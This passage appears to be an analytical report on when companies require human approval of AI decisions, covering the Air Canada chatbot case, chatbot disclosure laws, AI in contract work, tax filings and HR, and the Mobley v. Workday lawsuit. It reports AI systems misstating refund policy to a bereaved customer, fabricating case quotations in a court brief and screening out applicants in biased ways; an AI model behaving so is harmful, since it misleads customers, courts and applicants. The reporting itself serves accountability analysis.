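The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. To succeed, a customer must show that the company owed them a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. The tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care as a service provider and hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It found that relying on the chatbot was reasonable because customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another. That reliance caused a loss because Moffatt wouldn't have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

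Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" that in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* attributes the separate-entity claim to the airline, but in the decision it is Rivers's description of the airline's argument. Rivers held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

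He ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02. The damages appear to be C$10 too low, because the decision gives the total fare as C$1,630.36, but the two tickets add up to C$1,640.36.

The case carries limited legal weight. Business Law Today notes that the decision didn't come from a court, but considers it a useful reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. Air Canada never produced the contract terms it relied on, so the case didn't settle whether a company could use such terms to avoid liability. The airline also gave no information about how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may have been much simpler than a current AI agent.

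Rivers applied a standard of reasonable care, which doesn't require a person to approve every answer. Comparing the chatbot's answers with the airline's policy page might have exposed the mistake. Moffatt phoned the airline on the day of the first booking and learned the approximate bereavement fare, but the call didn't expose the mistake. There was no evidence that the employee mentioned whether customers could apply after travelling.

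The chatbot's message answered a policy question, but it also concerned a concession and went to a bereaved customer. A company that classified messages only by topic might have treated it as an ordinary answer about fares.

### Rules on disclosure and reaching a person

Lawmakers have since concentrated on telling customers when they are dealing with AI and giving them a way to reach a person. Spain has gone furthest on access to a person. *Spain bans chatbot-only support, sets a 3-minute reply rule* (Savko, 2026) reports that the country's Law 10/2025 bars companies from offering only automated support and requires them to answer 95% of calls within three minutes. The law covers large companies and providers of basic services such as energy and telecoms, which have until 28 December 2026 to comply.

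New EU rules give consumers the right to deal with a person when they buy financial products or contact a financial institution's customer service. Statement's opinion article *EU Seeks to Guarantee Consumer Rights* reports that some regulators want to extend this right to all consumer services, and argues that such rules stifle innovation.

Several US states already require companies to disclose chatbots, according to MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs*. A California bill would require large businesses to disclose customer service chatbots and provide timely access to a person, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), written before a hearing on 30 June. The committee's summary also claims that "everybody hates" generative AI chatbots, which is hard to reconcile with Gartner's finding that half of customers think AI makes things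 easier. An earlier version of the bill set a five-minute limit, which Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) criticized as too rigid. The proposed federal Keep Call Centers in America Act would also require disclosure and a transfer to a person on request, according to Contact Center Pipeline's *Automation, Refunds, and Rights to a Human*.

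Like *Moffatt*, some state chatbot laws place responsibility on the organization offering the chatbot. That organization must comply no matter who built the underlying model, according to IAPP's *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*. But California's law on companion chatbots exempts chatbots used only for customer service, according to Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025).

These access and disclosure rules don't require a person to approve a message before it is sent. A company could disclose its chatbot, answer every call within three minutes and still send a customer an answer like the one Moffatt received. The rules do make it harder to run customer service with very few people. In April, Gartner (2026) reported that 31% of service leaders had made or were planning AI-driven layoffs of frontline staff through the first quarter of 2027. A company that cuts staff because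 AI handles routine questions will still need enough people to respond when the chatbot fails and thousands of customers ask for a person at once.

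## Contracts, filings and compliance approvals

Companies usually decide in advance who may agree to a contract, because a contract often commits them for years. Legal and compliance approvals were on Zapier's "never" list (29%), but most of the work on a contract happens before anyone approves it. Surveys suggest that lawyers will hand much of this earlier work to AI while keeping the final decision.

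### One supplier contract, from request to signature

Suppose a hotel group wants a laundry company to wash its linen for three years at $240,000 a year. A hotel manager sends the request to the legal department, which has an AI agent. The last column of the table shows who usually does each step, judging by the surveys.

| Step | In the laundry contract | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The agent fills in the group's template with the price, dates and hotels | AI or a person, and a person checks |
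| Comparison | The supplier sends back its changes, and the agent compares them with the group's standard terms | AI, under a lawyer's supervision |
| Flagging | The agent marks two unusual clauses, a low limit on damages and an automatic renewal | AI, under a lawyer's supervision |
| Negotiation | The supplier offers a discount if the group accepts the low limit | People |
| Approval | A lawyer approves the terms and the operations director approves the price | People |
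| Signature | An officer of the company signs | People, at most companies |
| Tracking | Someone has to cancel 120 days before the contract renews for a fourth year | People, though many want AI to do it |

The negotiation shows why lawyers still handle the later steps. The group's standard terms make a supplier liable for up to $480,000 of damage, but the laundry company offers 5% off the price for a limit of $60,000. The discount would save $36,000 over three years. If the laundry ruined $300,000 of linen, the lower limit would cost the group $240,000, so the discount is worth taking only if the chance of such an accident is below 15%. The contract doesn't include that probability, so someone who knows the supplier has to estimate it.

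### What legal teams hand over

Lawyers seem most comfortable letting AI do the first reading. LegalOn, which sells AI for reviewing contracts, surveyed 452 in-house legal professionals in December 2025 and found that 78% were comfortable delegating the first review of a contract to an agent under a lawyer's supervision (Policarpio, 2026, *AI Adoption in Contract Review Doubles Year-Over-Year*). Legal teams spent an average of 3.1 hours reviewing each contract, so delegating could save them a lot of time. The question specified supervision, so we don't know how many would be comfortable without it.

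Chief legal officers already report similar uses. PYMNTS's *Legal Departments Move From Testing AI to Governing It* describes a survey of 224 of them for FTI Consulting and the legal software firm Relativity, in which 87% said their departments used generative AI, up from 44% in 2025. The most common uses were summarizing documents (83%) and identifying contract clauses (63%), neither of which commits the company to anything.

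Lawyers are divided over whether AI agents can draft contracts. In Bloomberg Law's *Agentic AI, the Next Big Thing, Still Unknown to Many Lawyers* (2025), a survey of about 750 lawyers, 32% said agents could draft contracts, and nearly 32% wouldn't trust agents with any legal task in the next year. More than half didn't know what AI agents were, so many may have been judging tools they had never seen.

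Many executives expect AI agents to negotiate contracts soon, but few companies use them for this now. *The State of Contracting 2026*, from contract management software vendor Icertis, reports that 53% of executives expect agents to negotiate deals with customers and suppliers autonomously within 12 months, while 44% of organizations don't sufficiently trust AI to act autonomously. In Foundry's survey for Zycus, only 6% of purchasing leaders already had agents negotiating for them. KPMG warned in 2025 that language models still struggle with long contracts and that relying on them to negotiate and execute agreements autonomously carries substantial risk.

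In a survey of more than 250 legal professionals by the legal services company Paragon Legal, 45% said final contract approval was off-limits for AI, and 42% said the same of ethics and compliance judgements, according to ABA Journal's *Nearly half of in-house legal professionals report internal conflict because of AI*. As with Zapier's "never" list, the other 55% don't necessarily let AI approve contracts. About a quarter had fully automated compliance alerts, and about a quarter had fully automated risk flagging, but these only alert a person to a possible problem.

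None of these legal surveys gives a separate figure for contract signing. The closest figure is from EY, which found that 19% of organizations let agents sign and execute contracts.

Legal teams want more help managing signed contracts than they have. In LegalOn's *2026 In-House Legal Pulse*, 64% wanted AI to do this and 15% had it. Deloitte's *AI contract life cycle management* (2026), a study with the electronic signature company DocuSign, found that 61% of organizations still extracted information from signed contracts manually. An unnecessary reminder about the laundry contract would waste a few minutes, but if the agent missed the cancellation date, the hotel group would pay for a fourth year. Someone should therefore still check the dates of the largest contracts.

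### How well lawyers can see what agents do

*Half of Legal Teams Are Poised to Close the Agentic AI Visibility*, a May 2026 Icertis press release, covers a survey of more than 1,000 US in-house legal professionals. Of those surveyed, 46% mainly used AI as an assistant that doesn't act on its own. Another 23% said AI occasionally handled tasks autonomously with humans in the loop, and nearly 10% said human review was already the exception.

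The full report, Icertis' *2026 Legal Outlook*, describes humans as "always" in the loop for the 23%, so "autonomously" may mean only that AI finishes a whole task before a person approves the result. More than 40% placed their organization's most sophisticated AI tools at a "supervised" level, where AI completes actions before a person reviews and approves them. Reviewing afterward is harmless for a summary that stays inside the legal department, but if the agent has already emailed an offer to the laundry company, the review comes too late to count as human approval.

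According to the release, 47% of the lawyers surveyed would detect an unauthorized or incorrect AI action only after it had happened. This includes 39% who would probably catch it afterwards and 8% who said it could go unnoticed for days or weeks. Another 39% were very confident that they could see their agents' actions in real time. These are the lawyers' own estimates, which the survey didn't test.

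The release makes legal departments sound readier than the report does. It says nearly 60% "are prepared to govern AI agents", while the report says almost 60% will be ready over the next 12 to 24 months. Only 23% had a comprehensive, documented policy for agents, which fits the report's wording better. Icertis recommends contract software as part of the answer to each problem it found, so it benefits if legal departments think they are unprepared.

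### Is accountability the real reason?

The usual explanation for keeping approval with people is that someone has to answer for a bad contract. Ironclad, which sells contract software, surveyed 822 in-house and law-firm respondents for *State of AI in Legal* (2026). Of these, 96% would use AI more if accountability for errors were clearly defined, while 49% had robust error policies. This seems to support the usual explanation, but the 96% probably overstates how much accountability holds respondents back, because few people would object to clearer rules.

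Legal departments do not agree on who would answer for an agent's mistake, which suggests that accountability is not the main reason for keeping human approval. When Icertis asked who would be responsible if an agent took an incorrect action for a team outside the legal department, 23% of respondents named the team that deployed the agent, 23% named the team that manages it, and 22% said it depended on the case. Only 10% expected the legal department to be accountable for a compliance failure. Many companies may therefore have a lawyer approve a contract without having decided what the lawyer is accountable for.

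Opinions about who should be liable are just as divided. *Human oversight remains key in legal profession’s adoption of artificial intelligence* (So, 2026) reports another Paragon Legal survey, of 500 legal professionals and business leaders in October 2025. If an AI recommendation led to a legal mistake, 64% would hold the organization liable and 60% would hold the professional overseeing the tool liable, so at least 24% chose both.

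Doubts about AI's accuracy explain part of the caution. Icertis found that only 26% of legal professionals were very confident that their AI was accurate enough for high-stakes decisions. In ABA Journal's article, two-thirds of respondents had needed to override or correct legal information from AI. Even if AI made fewer mistakes than lawyers, accountability would give companies a reason to keep human approval.

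Warren's *Agentic AI following GenAI’s growth trajectory in legal* reports on a 2026 Thomson Reuters Institute study in which fewer than 20% of respondents said their organizations used agents widely. The most common reason for hesitation was a general fear of the unknown, followed by the need for careful monitoring and oversight. The fear should fade as lawyers use agents more, so some of the reluctance may be temporary.

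Approval also makes a company safer only if the approver checks the work. In the October survey, 36% of respondents were applying AI insights that they hadn't fully validated, according to So. ABA Journal's *How much do legal leaders trust artificial intelligence in high-stakes decisions?* describes the same 36% as having used insights they didn't fully trust. The two descriptions differ, since a lawyer can check a clause thoroughly and still distrust the tool that suggested it. In either case, many professionals rely on AI output despite their doubts.

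### A contract can be valid though nobody read it

US law generally doesn't require a person to review a contract for it to be valid. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under Section 14, two "electronic agents", programs that can act without a person's review, can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms, as worded in the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction*. A program and a person can also form one.

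The drafters were thinking of simpler software, such as a program that orders goods when stock runs low. They wrote in their official comment that the intention needed for a contract comes from the programming and use of the machine. That makes sense if a hotel sets a program to order 200 towels whenever fewer than 50 are left, but it is less clear for an AI agent that reads a supplier's emails and decides what to offer. Proskauer points out that the developer and the user may also want different things, for instance if the developer steers purchases towards a preferred seller.

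New York's own electronic signature law doesn't mention electronic agents, but the federal E-SIGN Act recognizes contracts made through them if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

That condition leaves room for disputes about authority. Suppose the hotel group's agent may commit up to $50,000 but accepts an $80,000 deal. The supplier will argue that it couldn't have known about the limit and that the group put the agent in charge of buying. The group will reply that it never authorized the purchase. UETA leans towards holding the user responsible, but general contract law still applies. FBT Gibbons' *Contracting by Agent* argues that many apparent problems with forming contracts through agents are really about identity and authority. A company can avoid some of these problems by telling suppliers in writing what its agent may agree to.

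Liability is another reason to keep a person involved. According to Proskauer, the terms of early AI devices that could act for their users generally disclaimed responsibility for what the products did. The software can't be liable either, because it isn't a legal person. A company whose agent agrees to a bad deal may therefore have to bear the loss itself.

Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) highlights section 10(2) of UETA, which lets customers reverse a transaction if the agent gave them no way to prevent or correct an error. The right covers only mistakes by an individual dealing with someone else's program. A woman who types 1,000 towels instead of 100 into a shop's ordering agent may be able to cancel if she reports the mistake promptly, returns the towels and hasn't used them. If the hotel group's own agent orders 1,000 by mistake, the group has to rely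 on its contract or the general law of mistake.

Under section 10(2), a customer can't cancel a transaction because of an error if a confirmation screen gave them a chance to correct it. According to Stanford Law School, a customer who doesn't use that chance has arguably adopted the transaction as final. An approval step can therefore make a contract harder to cancel, even for a customer who clicks "confirm" without reading.

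### What lawyers must check

Lawyers also have professional duties that a purchasing manager doesn't. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association applies its model rules of conduct to generative AI. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do, must protect clients' confidential information, and remain responsible for their work. Those who manage other lawyers must set clear policies on using AI. The opinion is advisory, and each state disciplines lawyers under its own rules. The Texas ethics committee also expects lawyers to verify what AI produces (Opinion 705, 2025).

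Under Opinion 512, how much a lawyer must check AI output depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarize many long contracts may not have to read them all if she has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. The opinion is stricter about court filings, where lawyers must check AI output, including its citations, before they submit it.

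In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases in his opening brief were fabricated. He said he had written the drafts himself, used ChatGPT to improve the writing, and run the result through other AI tools to look for errors. He hadn't read the final text before filing it. The court held that the lawyer responsible for a filing must personally read and verify every citation in it. It declined to award legal fees to the other side, whose lawyers hadn't alerted the court to the false citations.

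A human approval rule alone wouldn't have prevented this, since a lawyer did approve the brief. Looking up the cases would have exposed the fabrications, but he didn't do it. Running the text through more AI tools was a poor substitute for that check, and it can be a poor substitute for checking payments too.

### Regulatory filings

Authorities rely on the facts in company filings, and the law often names who must vouch for them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their companies' reports. An authorized officer must also sign a US corporation's tax return, under penalty of perjury. AI could prepare every figure in these filings, but an officer would still have to certify or sign them.

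An incorrect tax return can be expensive even if nobody meant to deceive. Suppose an AI-prepared return deducts $1 million of non-deductible costs. At the 21% federal rate, the company underpays by $210,000. If the tax authority finds negligence, it can add a penalty of 20% of the underpayment, or $42,000, plus interest. The company can often avoid the penalty by correcting the return before the authority contacts it about an examination. An officer who wilfully signs a return without believing it to be true faces up to three years in prison.

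Waiting for approval can also lead to penalties. The penalty for filing a corporate return late is generally 5% of the unpaid tax for each month, up to 25%. If the $210,000 were still unpaid, filing one month late would cost the company $10,500. A company therefore needs a deputy who can sign when the usual approver is unavailable, as well as a rule requiring a signature.

Nearly three in five lawyers in the smaller Paragon survey weren't comfortable submitting AI-drafted documents to a regulator or court, according to ABA Journal. Organizations in EY's survey trusted agents less with regulatory filings than with financial transactions.

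The officer who signs the return relies on staff who know the figures, because no one person could check every number in a document hundreds of pages long. If AI replaces some of those staff, the company needs people to review particular entries, such as new deductions and large changes from the previous year, before the return reaches her.

### Are confidentiality agreements like invoices?

Some contracts seem as rule-bound as invoices. Before two companies discuss a possible deal, they often sign a confidentiality agreement, or non-disclosure agreement (NDA), promising not to reveal what they learn. Many companies use the same template hundreds of times a year. PwC favours an "exception-driven" model of contracting, similar to exception review for invoices.

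IDC would start with clause extraction, a much narrower task than signing an agreement. In its example, an agent that has proved accurate on standard NDA templates requests permission to extract their clauses on its own, but still sends custom agreements and any clause with a liability cap to a lawyer. IDC would reduce human review once lawyers rarely change the agent's results and the agent has missed no material obligation.

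The case for letting AI sign contracts is strongest when nobody has changed the template. Suppose a company signs 450 confidentiality agreements a year on its own unaltered form. If lawyers spend 20 minutes on each, they spend 150 hours a year approving wording that a lawyer has already approved. Ordinary software can confirm that the text matches the template word for word.

The comparison with invoices is weaker for the other 150. An invoice shows how much money is at stake, but a confidentiality agreement doesn't. One added sentence could let the other company use anything its staff remember, or cut the protection from five years to six months. The harm depends on what the company later shares, which could be a delivery timetable or the design of its next product.

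Even an unaltered nondisclosure template doesn't show whether the other party is a competitor or whether anyone authorized the talks. A company could reasonably let an agent sign the company's standard template with suppliers on an approved list, and require human approval for edited terms, new parties and any merger talks. It should also limit what staff may share under agreements the agent signs, because canceling an agreement doesn't erase what a competitor has already learned about a design.

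## Hiring, promotion and dismissal

A bad contract mostly harms the company that signed it, while a bad decision about a worker mostly harms the worker, who may never learn how the company reached it. That may be part of why hiring, promotions and layoffs were on Zapier's "never" list (30%). But HR departments also do a lot of work as routine as resetting a password, and some steps that look like preparation can determine the outcome of a decision before anyone approves it.

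### Eight steps and what a mistake costs

Suppose a parcel company uses an AI agent throughout its HR department. The table shows one mistake it might make at each step.

| Step | A possible mistake | Putting it right |
|---|---|---|
| Answering policy questions | The agent tells a driver he has 25 days of holiday, but he has 22 | HR corrects the answer, unless he has already booked a trip |
| Scheduling | The agent books two interviews for the same hour | Someone sends an email |
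| Screening applicants | The agent rejects a good dispatcher because her last employer used a different job title | Probably nobody does, because nobody at the company has seen her application |
| Ranking applicants | The agent ranks her 60th, and the recruiter reads only 50 applications | The recruiter would have to read further down the list |
| Setting pay | The agent offers her $4,000 less than colleagues who do the same work | The company can raise her pay if someone makes the comparison |
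| Promotion | The agent leaves a good supervisor off the list of candidates | The company can promote her later, but someone else now has the job |
| Discipline | The agent issues a warning for absences that were medical leave | HR can withdraw the warning, though her manager may remember it |
| Dismissal | The agent dismisses her for the same absences | The company can offer the job back, but she has lost wages and may have moved on |

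Of the three decisions, dismissal usually does the most harm to the individual. But a dismissed worker knows what happened and has a strong reason to complain, which gives the company a chance to find any mistake. A rejected applicant usually gets a standard email and applies elsewhere, so a fault in screening can continue unnoticed for years.

Ranking can also become screening without anyone deciding that it should. If the agent ranks 300 applicants and the recruiter reviews only the top 50, the other 250 are in effect rejected because of their rank. The company could still truthfully say that its AI only makes recommendations.

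### Where leaders put the boundary, and why

The main executive surveys either left out HR leaders or grouped them with other departments, so they mostly show where people outside HR would require human approval. In Workday's survey, three-quarters of respondents were comfortable with agents that work alongside them and recommend skills to develop. Far fewer would accept an agent as their manager, which would give it authority over them rather than an advisory role.

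Workday's *The Secret to AI Optimism and Adoption Is Setting Boundaries* reports that even for the tasks leaders trusted agents with most, only a minority trusted them to be fair and accurate: 39% for managing IT systems and 34% for helping with skills development. Hiring ranked lower, so its share was presumably below 34%.

One reason to keep people in charge of decisions about staff is that a computer may not have all the relevant facts. Stacie Haller, chief career advisor at the job-search website Resume Builder, says AI lacks context, empathy and judgement. For example, a supervisor's team may have missed its targets because she spent the spring training six new people. Her manager probably knows this, but the performance data may show only the missed targets.

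Fairness is a more complicated reason for human approval, because managers can be biased too. A model that learns from past hiring decisions can repeat the bias in them. Amazon abandoned a tool for ranking candidates after finding that it favored men (Duffy, 2025, *Lawsuit claims discrimination by Workday's hiring tech prevented people over 40*). A biased tool can affect every vacancy at every company that uses it, rather than just one manager's team. But a company can test a tool on thousands of applications, which it can't do with a manager.

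Companies also need to explain their decisions. Telling a worker that she lost her job because the system scored her 62 explains little, and a manager who approves the dismissal without knowing what went into the score can't explain it any better.

Experts told Axios that AI-based HR decisions could also expose companies to discrimination claims and other lawsuits (*Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds*, 2025). In Workday's survey, 44% named ethics and governance, which included bias, data privacy and legal challenges, among the biggest barriers to adopting agents.

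### What managers say they do

Managers' own accounts suggest that many already use AI beyond this boundary. Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired* reports a June 2025 survey of 1,342 US managers. About 65% used AI at work, and 94% of those, or about 61% of the whole sample (820 managers), used it to make decisions about people who report to them.

Most of the detailed results cover only about 820 of the managers surveyed. Of these, 78% used AI to determine raises, 77% promotions, 66% layoffs and 64% terminations. Asked how often they let AI make decisions without human input, 5% said all the time, 16% often and 24% sometimes.

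These figures are much lower as shares of all the managers surveyed. About 13% let AI decide alone often or all the time, 47% used it for promotions and 39% used it for terminations. The "half" in the headline is therefore about right for promotions but too high for firing. Law and the Workplace's *Survey of Managers Highlights the Widespread Use and Potential Risks* (2025) gives the 60% and the 20% one after the other without saying that they are shares of different groups, although its employment lawyers treat the results with caution ("if a recent survey is to be believed").

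The survey also leaves unclear what it means for AI to decide alone. The managers' most common main tool was ChatGPT (53%), which usually can't change salaries in a company's payroll system. A manager who asks it how to divide a bonus pool and copies the answer into a form might say that AI made the decision without human input. That would be rubber-stamping, since a person submitted the decision, and a director or HR may have reviewed it. Other managers may have counted a request to reword a performance review as using AI to determine a promotion.

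The sample was also limited to managers aged 25 or older with at least an associate degree, a household income of $75,000 or more and a job at a company with more than 11 employees. The online polling platform Pollfish recruited them, so the usual problems of opt-in panels apply, and their answers are self-reported. Resume Builder benefits from alarming results because it caters to job seekers, who are likely to share a story about AI firing workers.

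A similar survey from July 2026, ResumeTemplates.com's *3 in 5 Managers Use AI To Decide Who Gets Laid Off*, covers 1,000 US managers, also recruited through Pollfish. Of these, 59% used AI to help decide layoffs and 58% to help decide firings. According to the report, 43% let AI make a layoff decision with no human review at least occasionally, including 17% who did so often or all the time.

The 43% can't be compared with the 45% who let AI decide alone at least sometimes in 2025 to show a trend. The 2026 survey covered only managers at companies with more than 500 employees who already used AI for decisions about their staff, and its question was specifically about layoffs. The 2026 figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. If both describe all 1,000 managers, nearly three-quarters of those who use AI for layoffs have let it choose someone without review. Large companies usually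 involve HR and lawyers in layoffs, so some managers may have meant only that they passed on the AI's list unchanged.

Of the managers who used AI for layoffs, 31% had it consider frequent sick days or medical leave, and 14% had it consider age. Julia Toothacre, chief career strategist at ResumeTemplates.com, says that discrimination based on age, disability or protected medical leave is illegal. Human approval wouldn't help much if the approver were the manager who told the AI to consider sick leave.

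In both surveys, nearly all managers said they would step in if they disagreed with the AI (91% in 2026), but they can disagree only after forming their own view. Among managers who were very confident in AI's layoff decisions, 80% let it decide unsupervised at least occasionally, compared with 14% of those who were not very confident, so the managers most likely to rely on it are also the least likely to look for mistakes.

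Many employers may not know how their managers use AI in these decisions. In 2025, only 32% of managers who used AI to manage people had received formal training in doing so ethically. In 2026, 47% said their companies encouraged using AI to manage people, and 45% said theirs did not. An executive could therefore tell a pollster in good faith that AI will never manage layoffs while lower-level supervisors at the same company ask a chatbot whom to let go.

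Much of the software use in management is official, though. In a survey by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, 90% of American managers had at least one tool that automates part of management, compared with 79% in Europe and 40% in Japan, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026). These tools don't necessarily make decisions alone.

### What approval of the final choice leaves unreviewed

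Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job. Software scores every application and shows the top 50 to a recruiter, who invites eight people to interviews, and a manager approves the final choice. The company can say that a human approves every hire, but nobody there approved the other 950 rejections or saw those applications.

Suppose 100 of the applicants would do the job well and the software puts 30 of them in the top 50. That is much better than chance, since a random 50 would include only about five. The recruiter can spot and remove the 20 weaker candidates on her list. But she doesn't see the 70 good applicants who aren't on it, so the system seems to her to work well.

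The final choice can't repair unfair screening either. Suppose the applicants break down by age like this:

| Age | Applied | Shown to the recruiter | Share shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 600 | 38 | 6.3% |
| 40 and over | 400 | 12 | 3.0% |

People aged 40 and over make up 40% of applicants but only 24% of those the recruiter sees. If she and the manager then ignore age, the chance that they hire someone from the older group is 24%. A fair-minded approver passes on the imbalance and cannot notice it from her list. The gap might have an innocent explanation, such as a difference in qualifications, but someone would have to compare the 50 applicants on the list with the 950 left off it to find out.

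Requiring human approval of every rejection would take a lot of time. At three minutes each, reading 950 applications for a single vacancy takes 47.5 hours. A recruiter who instead confirms all the rejections in ten minutes spends about 0.6 seconds on each, which is too little time to review an application.

Reading a random sample takes much less time. If the recruiter reads 60 of the 950 rejected applications, which takes three hours, she should find about four of the 70 good applicants, with only about a 1% chance of finding none. She could then infer that the software is missing many more. Most of the good applicants it missed this time would still be rejected, but the company could change the scoring or show recruiters more applications. It could also limit automatic rejection to requirements that anyone can check, such as a truck driver's licence.

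### Mobley v. Workday

A US lawsuit is testing who is responsible when screening works this way. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its recruiting platform and was rejected every time. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let some of his claims continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*). At that stage, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so the order doesn't establish that Workday's software rejected him.

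Mobley applied for one customer service job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. Lin considered it plausible to infer from his night-time rejections that the decisions were automated. If they were, a rule requiring managers to approve every hire would not have helped him, because no manager would have seen his application. Speed alone doesn't prove that AI was involved, however, because ordinary software can instantly reject everyone who answers "no" to a question about a required certificate.

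Workday argued that the laws against discrimination by employers didn't cover it because it was a software vendor. Lin held that it could be liable as its customers' agent because Mobley had plausibly alleged that they delegated to it the job of rejecting applicants or moving them forward. "Agent" here has the older legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf.

Lin contrasted this with an employer that sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker wouldn't be liable, because the employer alone made the choice. According to Mobley, Workday's software helps make the choice by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Lin saw no legal basis for treating this screening differently because software did it. Otherwise, she reasoned, companies could escape liability for hiring decisions by handing them to AI.

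Lin dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday discriminated on purpose but allowed claims of disparate impact, where a practice significantly disadvantages a protected group, intentionally or not. Software can have this effect without being given an applicant's age. Mobley's resume listed his graduation year, 1995, which was enough to estimate his age. Lin later refused to dismiss a claim about other "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment, which can reflect an illness, according to ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'*. Workday told ITPro that its tools look only at job qualifications and that its customers keep full control of hiring.

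In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim. Winston Cooks' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a notice from the plaintiffs' lawyers, says the claim was open to people who had applied through Workday's platform at age 40 or older since September 2020. More than 15,000 joined. In June 2026, Lin also let claims under California law proceed, even though many plaintiffs live outside the state. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs alleged the screening originated from Workday's operations in California.

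Hoff reports in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (2026) that the plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to represent all affected applicants, arguing that individual lawsuits would be too expensive and complex to be realistic. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Judge Lin to break up the age group, for reasons set out in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The case concerns three features, which compare resumes with job postings, measure how well an application fits a vacancy, and find past applicants for new openings. Each customer decides whether to switch them on. Workday says that there is no evidence the features ever scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people, and that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject.

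Workday also points out that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a good reason not to blame AI for every rejection, but it is weak evidence about whether the features cause more rejections. The people who joined the lawsuit are largely those whom employers turned down or ignored, so they would report rejections from both groups even if the features had doubled the rejection rate.

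Lin has scheduled a hearing on both requests for 9 March 2027. If she grants Workday's request to break up the age-discrimination group, its members could still bring individual cases, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. The dispute already shows how hard it can be to establish, years later, whether software or a recruiter rejected a particular application. A company that wants to use human approval as a defence should record who opened each application and when.

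### California's law on firing and discipline

California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", requires human involvement in some decisions about staff, but not in hiring. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person can't do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for that decision.

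This rule may require little more than a quick click, though a click alone shouldn't satisfy it, because corroborating a decision means checking it against information. The reviewer can use either the data behind the system's output or other evidence, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) treats the whole list as mandatory, but under the law the evidence only "may include" these things.

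Whether a reviewer catches an AI's mistake can depend on which records they check. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of AI that reads timecards and flags an employee for chronic absence when she is on protected leave. A reviewer would see the leave by opening her personnel file, but might confirm the mistake after rereading only the timecards.

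The law also doesn't define "primarily relies", as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out. An employer could claim that its manager made the decision and only glanced at the score. To make this harder, the law shifts the burden of proof. Once someone shows that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must show either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. An employer will struggle to show that it didn't primarily rely on the system if a log shows that the manager opened the case for four seconds.

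An employer that relied primarily on a system must tell the employee so in writing when it announces the decision, and give her a description of her data if she asks. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, so a company that broke the rule in 40 dismissals might owe $20,000. Public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees, which could cost far more.

The definition of an automated decision system covers AI that produces a score or recommendation to assist a human decision. It therefore appears to cover a chatbot when a California manager asks it whom to dismiss, as well as specialist HR software. Choosing people for a layoff presumably also counts as a termination decision.

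Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in October 2025. It would have covered virtually all employment decisions, including hiring, evaluations and promotions, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that use even harmless tools. The narrower law wouldn't help any of the 950 rejected applicants in the screening example. California regulations in force since October 2025 apply anti-discrimination rules to employers' automated tools, but a ban on discrimination doesn't require anyone to read each application.

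### Article 22 and the meaning of "solely"

EU law restricts fully automated decisions in both hiring and firing. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Online recruiting without human intervention is an example in the regulation's preamble.

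Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities revised in 2018, adding a person who just clicks "approve" doesn't stop a decision from being "solely" automated. Human involvement must be meaningful. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If a recruiter routinely accepts the software's results without influencing them, the decision still counts as solely automated, even if the recruiter has a senior title.

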